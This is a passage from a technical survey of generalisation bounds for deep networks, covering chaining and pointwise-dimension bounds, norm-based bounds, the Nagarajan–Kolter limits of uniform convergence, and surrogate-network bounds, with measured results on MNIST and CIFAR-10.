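where C is an absolute constant and the integral runs from α to √2. The integral is the one in the majorizing-measure form of generic chaining, but without the supremum over networks.

Using many scales improves the rate here just as it did for covering numbers. Suppose the trained network has D(W, ε) = d/ε² in this distance, for some number d. A single scale gives a bound of order ε + √(d/n)/ε. The best choice is ε = (d/n)^(1/4), for a total of 2(d/n)^(1/4). In the multiscale bound, the integral of √d/ε is √d log(√2/α), and choosing α = √(d/n) gives

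√(d/n) · (1 + log √(2n/d)).

The rate is therefore √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, for d = 100 the two bounds are 0.20 and 0.06 with a million examples, and 0.063 and 0.008 with 100 million.

This comparison keeps the distance fixed. The one-shot theorem also allows distances based on average absolute differences, which can be much smaller than root-mean-square differences, so neither theorem is always better.

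The proof of the multiscale theorem begins with symmetrisation. With the real and ghost samples held fixed, only the signs are random, and chaining bounds the supremum over any fixed set of networks. The complexity of a network does not depend on the signs, so one can group the networks by complexity and apply the peeling lemma. The lemma gives each network a bound in terms of its own complexity and adds the log log n term.

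The usual swapping argument then removes the signs. It still works for a bound that varies between networks, because swapping a training example with its ghost changes neither the prior nor the distance between networks, which is computed on both samples together. The resulting bound limits how far the average loss on the ghost sample can exceed the training loss.

The last step averages over the ghost sample, which turns the average loss on that sample into the expected loss. Li and Xu apply Jensen's inequality to exponential moments so that the high-probability guarantee still holds after averaging. They then show that the complexity averaged over ghost samples is at most √2 times the complexity in the mixed distance, plus a term of order 1/√n. This distance still includes a population part, so computing the bound from the training sample alone requires further assumptions.

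### Restrictions on the prior and the complexity measure

If the prior could depend on the training sample, it could put all its mass on the trained network, and the pointwise dimension would be zero at every scale. A network that has memorised a million random binary labels has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2, but with δ = 0.01 the one-shot formula would give a bound of 0.0024.

Ordinary chaining allows nets built from the sample because it first bounds the supremum of a random-sign process with the sample held fixed. Similarly, while the ghost sample is present in the pointwise proof, the prior may depend on both samples if swapping a real example with its ghost leaves the prior unchanged, since such a prior contains no information about which of the two was used for training. A prior built from the training sample alone does not meet this condition. The final theorem has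 no ghost sample and requires a prior independent of the data.

The complexity measure must also assign each network the same value when we restrict the class to a subset, a property Li and Xu call subset homogeneity. Suppose we instead computed a network's complexity from the smallest set that contains it. A set with one network has Rademacher complexity zero, so every network would have complexity zero, and the memorising network would again appear to generalise. A valid pointwise bound holds on every subset with the same values. Li and Xu show that subset homogeneity is necessary and, for a complexity measure that does not depend on the data, also sufficient up to a small increase in the bound from peeling.

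Pointwise dimension has this property up to constants. Let H be a subset that contains W. Moving the prior mass of every network to the nearest network in H gives a new prior supported on H. Mass within ε of W moves by at most ε, because W is in H, so it ends within 2ε of W. The new prior therefore gives the 2ε-neighbourhood of W at least as much mass as the old prior gave the ε-neighbourhood. Replacing the old prior with the new one at most doubles the truncated integral.

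### Lower bounds

How much of these bounds is unavoidable? Write A(W) for the one-shot complexity term, the smallest value over ε of ε + √(D(W, ε)/n), using the difference between gaps as the distance. Li and Xu prove that, for every sample and every prior,

sup_W |gap(W)| ≥ (1/2) sup_W A(W).

The proof takes ε to be the largest distance between two networks. Every neighbourhood then has mass 1, so A(W) is at most ε, which is at most twice the largest absolute gap. The result is general but less informative than it seems, because this distance depends on the unknown gaps.

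The lower bound for chaining concerns averages over samples. Let J be the integral of √D(W, ε) from 0 to 1 for the worst network under the best prior, with distances computed on the training sample only. For n ≥ 2, there are positive constants c and C with

E sup_W |gap(W)| ≥ (c E J − C sup_W E ℓ(W)) / √(n log n).

Besides the factor √(log n), this inequality loses a term proportional to the largest expected loss in the set.

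Two earlier examples show the limits of a general theorem. In the first, which uses all patterns of zeros and ones on d equally likely values, chaining gives the correct order, √(d/n). The largest one-shot complexity term also has this order under the uniform prior, and choosing the prior after seeing the sample would not reduce the order of the multiscale term. In the second, which has many rare outcomes of total probability q, chaining gives √q, but the largest one-shot term has the correct order, q.

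All these lower bounds concern the worst network in a set. None can hold for each network separately, because a network may have no gap and still have positive complexity. For example, with two equally likely values, all four patterns of losses on them, and a uniform prior, the function whose loss is always zero has a gap of exactly zero. Yet this function's one-shot complexity is 0.0003 if the first value appears 500,300 times in a million examples, and its multiscale complexity is positive for every sample. A generalisation bound can therefore be sharp for a class of networks but loose for the trained network.

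### Earlier pointwise bounds

The integral itself comes from Fernique and Talagrand, who used it to bound a supremum. In 2003, Audibert and Bousquet, in *PAC-Bayesian Generic Chaining*, observed that a majorizing measure plays the same role as a PAC-Bayesian prior. They approximate each function f through a sequence of finite sets, with p_j(f) as its approximation in the j-th set. For a single function, the main part of their bound is

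5 Σ_j √(d_j² log(1/π_j(p_j(f))) / n),

where d_j is the distance between successive approximations and π_j the prior carried over to the j-th set. (In the bound for new data, both factors are averages over a ghost sample.) Levels at which the approximation stays the same contribute nothing, and no supremum appears. Their theorem also covers randomised predictors, for which a Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the logarithm.

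Audibert and Bousquet regarded the ghost sample as a drawback when the bound must be computed from training data. It is an advantage when unlabelled test inputs are already available, because they can help to build the approximating sets. The journal version, *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds* (2007), develops the same combination and connects it with Rademacher bounds.

A 2010 preprint by Andreas Maurer interpreted pointwise dimension as a description length: log₂(1/π(B(t, ε))) is roughly the number of bits needed to locate t to within ε. For the uniform prior on the unit interval, locating an interior point to within 0.01 takes about log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits. Maurer used these description lengths to bound the Fernique–Talagrand integral from above and below. *Majorizing Measures, Codes, and Information* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023) describes the preprint as little noticed and builds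 on its interpretation of pointwise dimension.

Chu and Raginsky construct the codes more directly. At level k, the code describes t with ℓ_k(t) bits at resolution ρ_k, and the resolutions shrink to zero. For a process whose increments satisfy P(|X_s − X_t| ≥ u d(s, t)) ≤ 2 exp(−u²), they prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−u²), every t satisfies

|X_t − X_{t_0}| ≤ (u + 1) Σ_k ρ_{k−1} √((ℓ_k(t) + 1) log 2 + log(1/p_k)),

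where the positive weights p_k add up to 1. The proof is a weighted union bound at every level. In any uniquely decodable code, the numbers 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as shares of the failure probability. Points with short descriptions receive large shares and smaller bounds.

These process bounds assume a known, fixed distance. For the generalisation gap, the natural distance between losses depends on the sample, so Li and Xu need the ghost sample and the mixed distance.

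### Mutual information and lifting

Another line of work bounds the average gap of a learning algorithm using the mutual information I between the sample and the trained weights, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The basic bound is of order √(I/n). It ignores distances between networks and can be infinite when the algorithm computes real-valued weights deterministically. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) combines this approach with chaining. It takes finer and finer approximations of the trained weights, multiplies the scale of each by the square root of its mutual information with the sample, and adds up the results.

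For example, suppose the algorithm returns a number between 0 and 1. The exact number may carry infinite information about the sample, but its first k binary digits carry at most k log 2. With scale 2^(−k), the sum of 2^(−k) √(k log 2) over all k is finite, about 1.1. Such a bound applies to the average over training runs, whereas the theorem of Li and Xu applies to the network that one run produces. *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) modifies this method and gives two examples where the modified version overcomes difficulties in applying the original.

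Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, also averages, but fixes the distribution of the selected point. Let Z be a point chosen after seeing a Gaussian process X, subject to the condition that Z has distribution μ. Up to constants, the largest possible expected value of X_Z equals

∫ √r_μ(σ) dσ,

where the rate-distortion function r_μ(σ) is the smallest mutual information between Z and an approximation to it with a root-mean-square error of at most σ. The majorizing measure theorem describes the worst case over the whole set. Liu's formula is sharp for every μ.

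The proof relies on lifting, which replaces single points with long sequences in which each point appears with its frequency under μ, and uses an independent copy of the process for each position. Permuting the positions turns any such sequence into any other without changing distances. The lifted process therefore has the same structure around every point, and Dudley's integral is known to be sharp for Gaussian processes with this symmetry. Applying that result and translating back to the original process gives the formula. Liu also uses the formula to give a new proof of the majorizing measure theorem.

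If the points lie in Euclidean space and Z has covariance matrix Σ, the expected value of X_Z is at most a constant times the trace of √Σ. Suppose Z has standard deviation 0.001 in each of 10,000 perpendicular directions. The trace is then 10, whereas the corresponding quantity for the whole ball, R√p, is about 316 when R = √10 and p = 10,000. The bound adapts to the region where Z concentrates without dividing the ball into shells. However, applying it to a trained network requires some knowledge of the distribution of trained weights.

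Liu reports that Ramon van Handel later derived a comparison theorem from Liu's result, and that an internal OpenAI model used it in a short proof of the Bernoulli theorem. Bednorz and Latała first proved this theorem, which characterises suprema for random signs.

### Pointwise bounds for Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes allow a cleaner pointwise theorem because their distances are not random. Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Complexity for Gaussian Fields*, considers a process on a finite set that is zero at some reference point. Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of X_x, and let Φ(x) be the integral of √D(x, ε) from 0 to 4σ(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, every x satisfies

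X_x ≤ C (max{Φ(x), r₀} + max{σ(x), s₀} √(log(eM/δ))),

where r₀ and s₀ are floors and M counts the shells in two rounds of peeling, one by Φ and one by σ. No ghost sample or mixed distance is necessary. The integral also stops at a multiple of the point's own standard deviation, while the integral of Li and Xu runs to √2 for every network.

An example by Xu shows how much a supremum over a whole set can overestimate the process at the vector an estimator selects. The set contains a "hub" of M + 1 perpendicular vectors of length R and a "cloud" of N = M^K longer ones, also perpendicular, of length R√K/8. The process is the inner product of each vector with one standard Gaussian vector. Its range is of order R√(log M) on the hub alone, and larger by a factor of order K on the whole set, where K can grow without limit. Xu analyses an estimator that searches the whole set but penalises length,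 and shows that it almost always selects from the hub. The pointwise bound then has the smaller order, even though the cloud remains in the set.

Hu and Simchi-Levi remove the peeling terms from Xu's upper bound. They keep the cost of each point's own chain throughout the proof, instead of replacing it with the worst cost in a shell. For sub-Gaussian increments, their bound is a constant times

Φ(x) + σ(x) √(log(e/δ)),

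where σ(x) now denotes the distance to the reference point. The floors and the factor M have disappeared. Their theorem also covers increments with heavier tails and processes that combine several kinds of tail, each with its own distance and prior.

The sub-Gaussian version applies directly to the Frobenius ball if we use the fixed distance βK‖W − W′‖_F/√n, up to a constant, and take the zero network as the reference point. Under the uniform prior on the ball, the complexity term is then of order

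βK‖W‖_F √(p (1 + log(R/‖W‖_F)) / n).

The trained norm replaces one factor of R without any dyadic shells, but K still refers to the whole ball and p remains. The bound cannot account for a trained network using only a few directions, because it uses a uniform prior on the weights and a distance that treats all directions alike.

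## What the bounds give on trained networks, and the limits of uniform convergence

Only measurements can show whether a bound that adapts to the trained network is small enough to be useful. Li and Xu computed theirs for networks trained on two standard image datasets, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs in ten classes). To make the pointwise dimension computable, they bound it by a quantity called the Riemannian Dimension, which sums, over all layers, the product of the effective dimension of the layer's input features and the layer's combined input and output width. The effective dimension counts the directions in which the features are large enough to matter at a chosen scale ε, and weights each one by the logarithm of its size. A direction's size here also depends on the weight norm and on the local Lipschitz constant of the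 layers above.

### Measured dimensions

Li and Xu trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, each with nine hidden layers. The first two hidden layers always have 2,048 units, and the other seven share a width between 64 and 4,096. In the table, the gap is the test error minus the training error, and the last column is calculated from the reported dimension d with n = 60,000.

| Hidden width | Gap | Spectral-norm measure | Weights (millions) | VC dimension (billions) | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | √(d/n) |
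|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0205 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.0 | 0.93 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| 128 | 0.0187 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 | 0.96 | 61.0 | 31.9 |
| 256 | 0.0191 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.7 | 1.06 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| 512 | 0.0186 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4 | 1.35 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.0215 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 14.2 | 2.34 | 52.7 | 29.6 |
| 2,048 | 0.0160 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 35.2 | 6.12 | 49.7 | 28.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.0210 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 114.9 | 21.33 | 48.0 | 28.3 |

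The VC column contains pL log p, which bounds the VC dimension up to a constant. The spectral-norm column contains the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The dimensions are on a different scale from this bound, because they enter a bound only after being divided by n and square-rooted.

The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. For these networks, n is 50,000, and Li and Xu report no spectral-norm measure.

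| Depth | Gap | Weights (millions) | VC dimension (billions) | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0752 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| 32 | 0.0695 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 44 | 0.0627 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 56 | 0.0637 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 74 | 0.0615 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 110 | 0.0576 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension falls by a quarter as the number of weights grows 19-fold, but the generalisation gap does not follow the dimension (rank correlation −0.07). Part of the variation in the gap is probably chance, since an error of 2% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.0014. On CIFAR-10, the gap falls by 23% overall and the dimension by 71%, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the ResNets differ only in depth, and depth alone has a slightly stronger rank correlation with the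 gap (−0.94). These six networks are therefore not enough to distinguish the Riemannian Dimension from any other quantity that falls with depth.

### What these numbers certify

The dimension in the tables is the d in Li and Xu's bound, which has the form C√((d + log(1/δ))/n) with an unspecified constant C. They evaluated d at a single scale ε, chosen by numerical search to minimise the one-scale version of their bound, which also adds the approximation error at that scale. Ignoring C, the bound is therefore at least 28 for the widest MNIST network and at least 7 for the deepest ResNet. Both bounds are vacuous, because the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1.

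For the MNIST network, √(d/n) is below 1 only if d is less than 60,000, which is 1/800 of the reported value. To match the measured gap of 0.021, d would have to be about 26. The corresponding value for ResNet-110 is 166.

Li and Xu point out that their Riemannian Dimension is up to a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension. It compares less well with the number of weights, which it exceeds for every network in the tables except the widest one on MNIST. It is 11 times as large as the number of weights at width 64 and 33 times as large for ResNet-20. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Riemannian Dimension, which already includes its logarithms, whereas a parameter-count bound multiplies the number of weights by a term such as log(3βKR).

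The reported effective ranks, which count directions without weighting them, show that the large values come mainly from the first three layers. In the widest MNIST network, the features entering the second layer use all 2,048 directions and those entering the third use 1,009 of 2,048, while the features entering the last seven layers occupy only 12 to 59 of 4,096. Multiplying each rank by the layer's combined width and adding the results gives 17.7 million, of which the first three layers contribute 94%. At width 64, the total is 14.8 million and their share is 99.9%. The total therefore rises with width, and the dimension falls only because the average logarithmic weight drops from 4.4 to 2.7. Compression in the later layers keeps the rise in the total small. At full rank, the last seven layers of the widest network would contribute about 218 million instead of 1.1 million. Li and Xu credit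 this compression with the large improvement over the VC dimension.

### Approximations in the experiments

Li and Xu replaced the local Lipschitz constants in their bound with products of the trained spectral norms, so the computed values are only estimates and would not guarantee good generalisation even if they were small. Sharper constants could make a large difference, because a smaller constant lowers the weight of each direction and can move it below the threshold for being counted. Computing the dimension from the training sample alone also requires the features to have little energy, on new data, outside the directions found in the training sample. Li and Xu leave open when trained networks satisfy this condition.

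For the ResNet figures, Li and Xu saved memory by estimating the feature spectra from random projections onto at most one eighth of the original dimensions. For ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, every rank they list is exactly one eighth of the feature dimension, such as 384 of 3,072 at the input. The projections evidently capped these ranks, so the true ranks may be higher.

They also treated the ResNets as plain fully connected networks. This ignores the shortcuts, so the product of spectral norms can be far smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose each of ten blocks outputs x + Wx, where W has spectral norm 0.1. The product of the norms is 10⁻¹⁰, but the network still passes on at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of any change in its input. This may explain why the reported rank at the input falls from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-110. Both networks receive the same images, so the drop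 must come from the estimated Lipschitz constants, the weight norm or the chosen scale, rather than from feature learning.

### Norm bounds for convolutional networks

Some papers report much smaller values for norm-based bounds, but under special conditions. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in an image. Written as a weight matrix, the layer contains a copy of the kernel for each position, so its Frobenius norm is the kernel's norm times the square root of the number of positions. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts layer peeling so that only the kernel's norm enters the product. For ten layers with non-overlapping kernels of size 2, and pixels of similar magnitude, this reduces the bound by a factor of about six million.

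Galanti and colleagues tested the idea on networks with four convolutional layers and one or two fully connected layers, trained to separate two classes of synthetic images. They kept the norms small by fixing the norm of every layer except the last, applying weight decay to the last layer, and using the squared loss. With more than 10,000 examples, the product of the norms divided by √n was below 1 for the five-layer network, and they call their bounds "almost non-vacuous".

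However, that ratio is only one factor in their theorem. Another is the square root of the product of the kernel sizes, which is at least √(9⁴) = 81 for four layers of 3 × 3 kernels. Depth contributes a further factor of at least 6.4. For pixels of norm 1, the leading term is therefore more than 500 times the plotted ratio. If the ratio equals 1 at 10,000 examples and the norms stay constant, this term stays above 1 until there are about 2.7 billion examples. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not practical in general.

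Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks on MNIST when the number of classes is small. The bound multiplies √((d + 1)/n), where d is now the number of input pixels, by a norm for each layer. For a fully connected layer, this norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. With ReLU, the bound has no separate depth factor, but it still depends on depth through the product of the norms. A small number of classes helps because passing from the network's outputs to its classification margin introduces a factor of 2M for M classes. This factor is 4 for two classes and 20 for ten, compared with 6 and 190 in the earlier result that Truong improves.

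The results are very different under ordinary training. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated the bound of Galanti and colleagues on a convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, both trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The resulting bound on the error rate was about 3 million for the first network and 4 × 10¹⁹ for the second. Bazinet and colleagues attribute these values to the loss function, because a network that classifies all its training examples correctly can reduce the cross-entropy further by increasing its weights.

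The same effect can distort comparisons between networks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that norm-based bounds can be anti-correlated with generalisation, meaning that networks with larger bounds tend to do better on new data. Galanti and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy training may explain this finding, since it comes from a large experiment that used that loss for every network.

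Newer bounds are designed to avoid some of the norm products. Ledent and colleagues and *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* use loss augmentation, which adds a penalty when a layer's activations become too large. The largest activation measured on the training sample can then replace a worst-case product over the layers below. This removes one source of looseness, but the bound must still control the layers above.

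### Norms that grow with the sample

A bound can be numerically too large and still show correctly how additional data help. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that some norm bounds instead grow with the sample size n while the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, processing one example at a time until 99% of the sample had an output margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancels the factor 1/√n in the bounds, so the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew like n^0.68. At these rates, going from 128 to 32,768 examples reduces the test error by a factor of 11 and increases the bounds by a factor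 of 43.

The distance between the initial and the trained weights also grew, at least like n^0.4. The radius of the ball would still have to grow if it were centred at a typical trained network instead of at the initial weights, because two networks trained from the same starting point on different samples were also further apart for larger n.

The appendices of *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) show how much the result depends on the training procedure.

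| Network and batch size | Norm bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, one example per step | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Deep network, 32 examples per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) |

Larger batches make the weight updates less noisy, and the bounds then shrink as n grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the error. With the squared loss, the norms still grew roughly like n^0.3, even though the minimum lies at a finite distance from the starting point. But Galanti and colleagues found that their norm product stayed bounded as n increased, so suitable regularisation can stop the growth.

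For the Frobenius ball, the relevant quantity is the joint norm measured from zero. In a six-layer network of width 256, it grew roughly as n^0.42 beyond 8,192 examples. If the joint norm in the running example grew at this rate from 10 at a million examples, it would reach 17.9 at four million. The layer-peeling bound would then be 169 times larger, because it grows with the tenth power of the norm. The logarithmic parameter-count bound would fall from 0.39 to 0.23, compared with 0.19 if the norm stayed constant. The logarithmic bound therefore still shrinks at close to the square-root rate in the sample size when the norms grow, but it depends on the number of weights.

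### How uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples where no choice of norm solves the problem. A simple version of their idea uses inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. A learning procedure returns a classifier that is right everywhere except at −x_i, the negatives of the training inputs. A new input is almost surely not one of these finitely many points, so the classifier's true error is zero. But the negated sample is as likely to be drawn as the original one, and the classifier is always wrong on it. A uniform bound on the absolute gap between training and true error must also cover this sample, where the gap is 1.

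A bound may fail with probability δ, so one might try to exclude the troublesome samples. Nagarajan and Kolter allow for this when they define the tightest possible uniform bound for a given learning procedure. They consider any collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and keep only the networks that the procedure learns from these samples. No restriction on the weights can give a smaller set that still contains all these networks. For each collection, they take the largest absolute gap between the expected loss of any of these networks and its average loss on any sample in the collection. The tightest bound is the smallest value of this gap over all such collections.

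Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier whose input has two parts. The first is a signal 2yu, where y is the label ±1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is a Gaussian noise vector in D dimensions, with variance 32/D in each dimension. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

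On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The new noise vector is almost perpendicular to the noise weights and contributes a random amount of size 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, this is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the weights already include the input's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length times the label, about 32y, so the output is about 36y and has the right sign. If the noise vector changes sign while the signal and the label stay the same, the contributions are 4y and about −32y, and the classifier is wrong.

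Flipping the sign of every noise vector in a sample produces another sample with the same distribution. For δ ≤ 1/4, any set of samples with probability at least 1 − δ must therefore contain a sample and its flipped version such that the classifier learned from the first has a small error rate ε on new data but misclassifies every point in the second. The tightest uniform convergence bound is then at least 1 − ε.

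This example also reproduces the growth in the norms. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. The norm-based complexity for linear predictors, divided by the margin, is therefore 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 0.94 for every n. Symmetrisation doubles it to 1.9. The norm is large because the weights contain noise from every training example, but this noise barely affects predictions on new data.

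In a second example, an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units has to tell which of two spheres an input lies on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained the network on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and its test error fell like n^(−1/2). They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label. The new set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. Around each training point, the decision boundary bends far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. These distortions are so small that random test points almost never fall within them.

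### How far the argument reaches

In these examples, the training loss on the altered sample far exceeds the expected loss, so the generalisation gap is close to −1. A bound only on how far the expected loss exceeds the training loss could therefore remain small. The chaining bound for the Frobenius ball cannot, because its proof uses only the sub-Gaussian size of the increments. That size is the same for gap(W) and −gap(W), so the same complexity term bounds both. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but they know of no simple way to make existing techniques one-sided.

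The construction no longer works when the outer sphere has radius 2 instead of 1.1, because the network then classifies the altered sample perfectly. It also weakens if n is too large for the size of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest informally that practical bounds would still fail with radius 2, because such bounds usually assume little about the data beyond a limit on the input length. The bounds must therefore also hold for two spheres close enough together to fall within the small distortions that remain in the boundary.

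Weight decay is a more important exception for the Frobenius ball. The examples do not use it, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats the caveat that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent includes explicit regularisation. Li and Xu used weight decay in all their experiments, so the negative results do not directly apply to their networks, although a norm bound could still be large for them.

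The result is compatible with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability is a property of an entire problem, whereas the question here concerns one algorithm on one distribution. An algorithm may generalise well on the data it is given even if the problem is not learnable for every distribution.

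Making a bound depend on the trained weights does not avoid this problem. If its value depends only on the weights, it is the same for the original sample and the altered one. It must exceed the large absolute gap on the altered sample, so it is also large for the sample that produced the network. Nagarajan and Kolter use this argument to show that bounds such as ‖W‖/√n cannot be useful in their examples. Dyadic peeling over the Frobenius norm gives a bound of this type.

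### Replies that use a simpler network

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small error and a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence cannot extend this guarantee to the original classifier. Fresh data can extend it, because the two classifiers' error rates differ by at most the fraction q of new inputs on which they disagree, and estimating q requires no labels. For example, if they agree on all 1,000 independent inputs in a sample, with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.46% of all inputs.

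Bazinet and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They prove a bound for a simple surrogate network, then add an upper bound on its disagreement with the target network, measured on unlabelled data not used to train the target. They make no assumptions about the target's architecture or training. In the table below, the first row gives measured test errors, and the other rows give bounds on the error rate that hold with 99% confidence.

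| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the target network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | 3 × 10⁸% | 4 × 10²¹% |
| Partition-based bound | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate stored in few bits | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

Than and Phan introduced the partition-based bound in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). In this comparison, the bound is close to the 90% error of random guessing, even though Bazinet and colleagues used held-out data to build the partition.

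The surrogate bounds are the only informative ones in the table, but they explain less than their size suggests. The best bound comes from training a second network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so it does not depend on that network's complexity. For the surrogates stored in few bits, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data, then fitted a very small correction on the remainder. On CIFAR-10, this correction improved the network only slightly, if at all. Most of the guarantee again comes from testing a network on data it has not seen. With labels, one could test the target network directly, and for the CIFAR-10 network, Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 labelled test images give a bound of about 7.4%.

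The method is most useful when labels are scarce or when one network is to be replaced with another. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models, trained to classify product reviews, with versions quantised to 4 bits per weight. For suitable 4-bit versions, they could guarantee that quantising changes the error rate by no more than about 2 percentage points, although the original models were too large for a non-vacuous compression bound.

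Li and Xu's pointwise bounds can also avoid the argument against weight-dependent bounds, because they measure the distance between two networks partly on the training sample. In the linear example, the trained classifier and the one without noise weights are close together because they have the same losses on the original training sample and almost the same losses on new data. A prior that favours classifiers without noise weights therefore gives the neighbourhood of the trained classifier a large mass. On the altered sample, the trained classifier is always wrong and the one without noise weights is always right, so the distance between them is large. The bound can thus be small for the original sample and large for the altered one.

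Using this advantage requires information about new data. A classifier that relies only on the noise also fits the training sample perfectly, so training loss alone is not enough to distinguish it from one that has learned the signal. Unlabelled data can supply the missing part of the distance, as in the surrogate method. Without unlabelled data, Li and Xu need their condition on the features and a prior that gives enough mass to the networks training finds. The Riemannian Dimension is an attempt to construct such a prior for deep networks, but its measured values are still hundreds of times too large on MNIST and about 50 times too large for the deepest ResNet.
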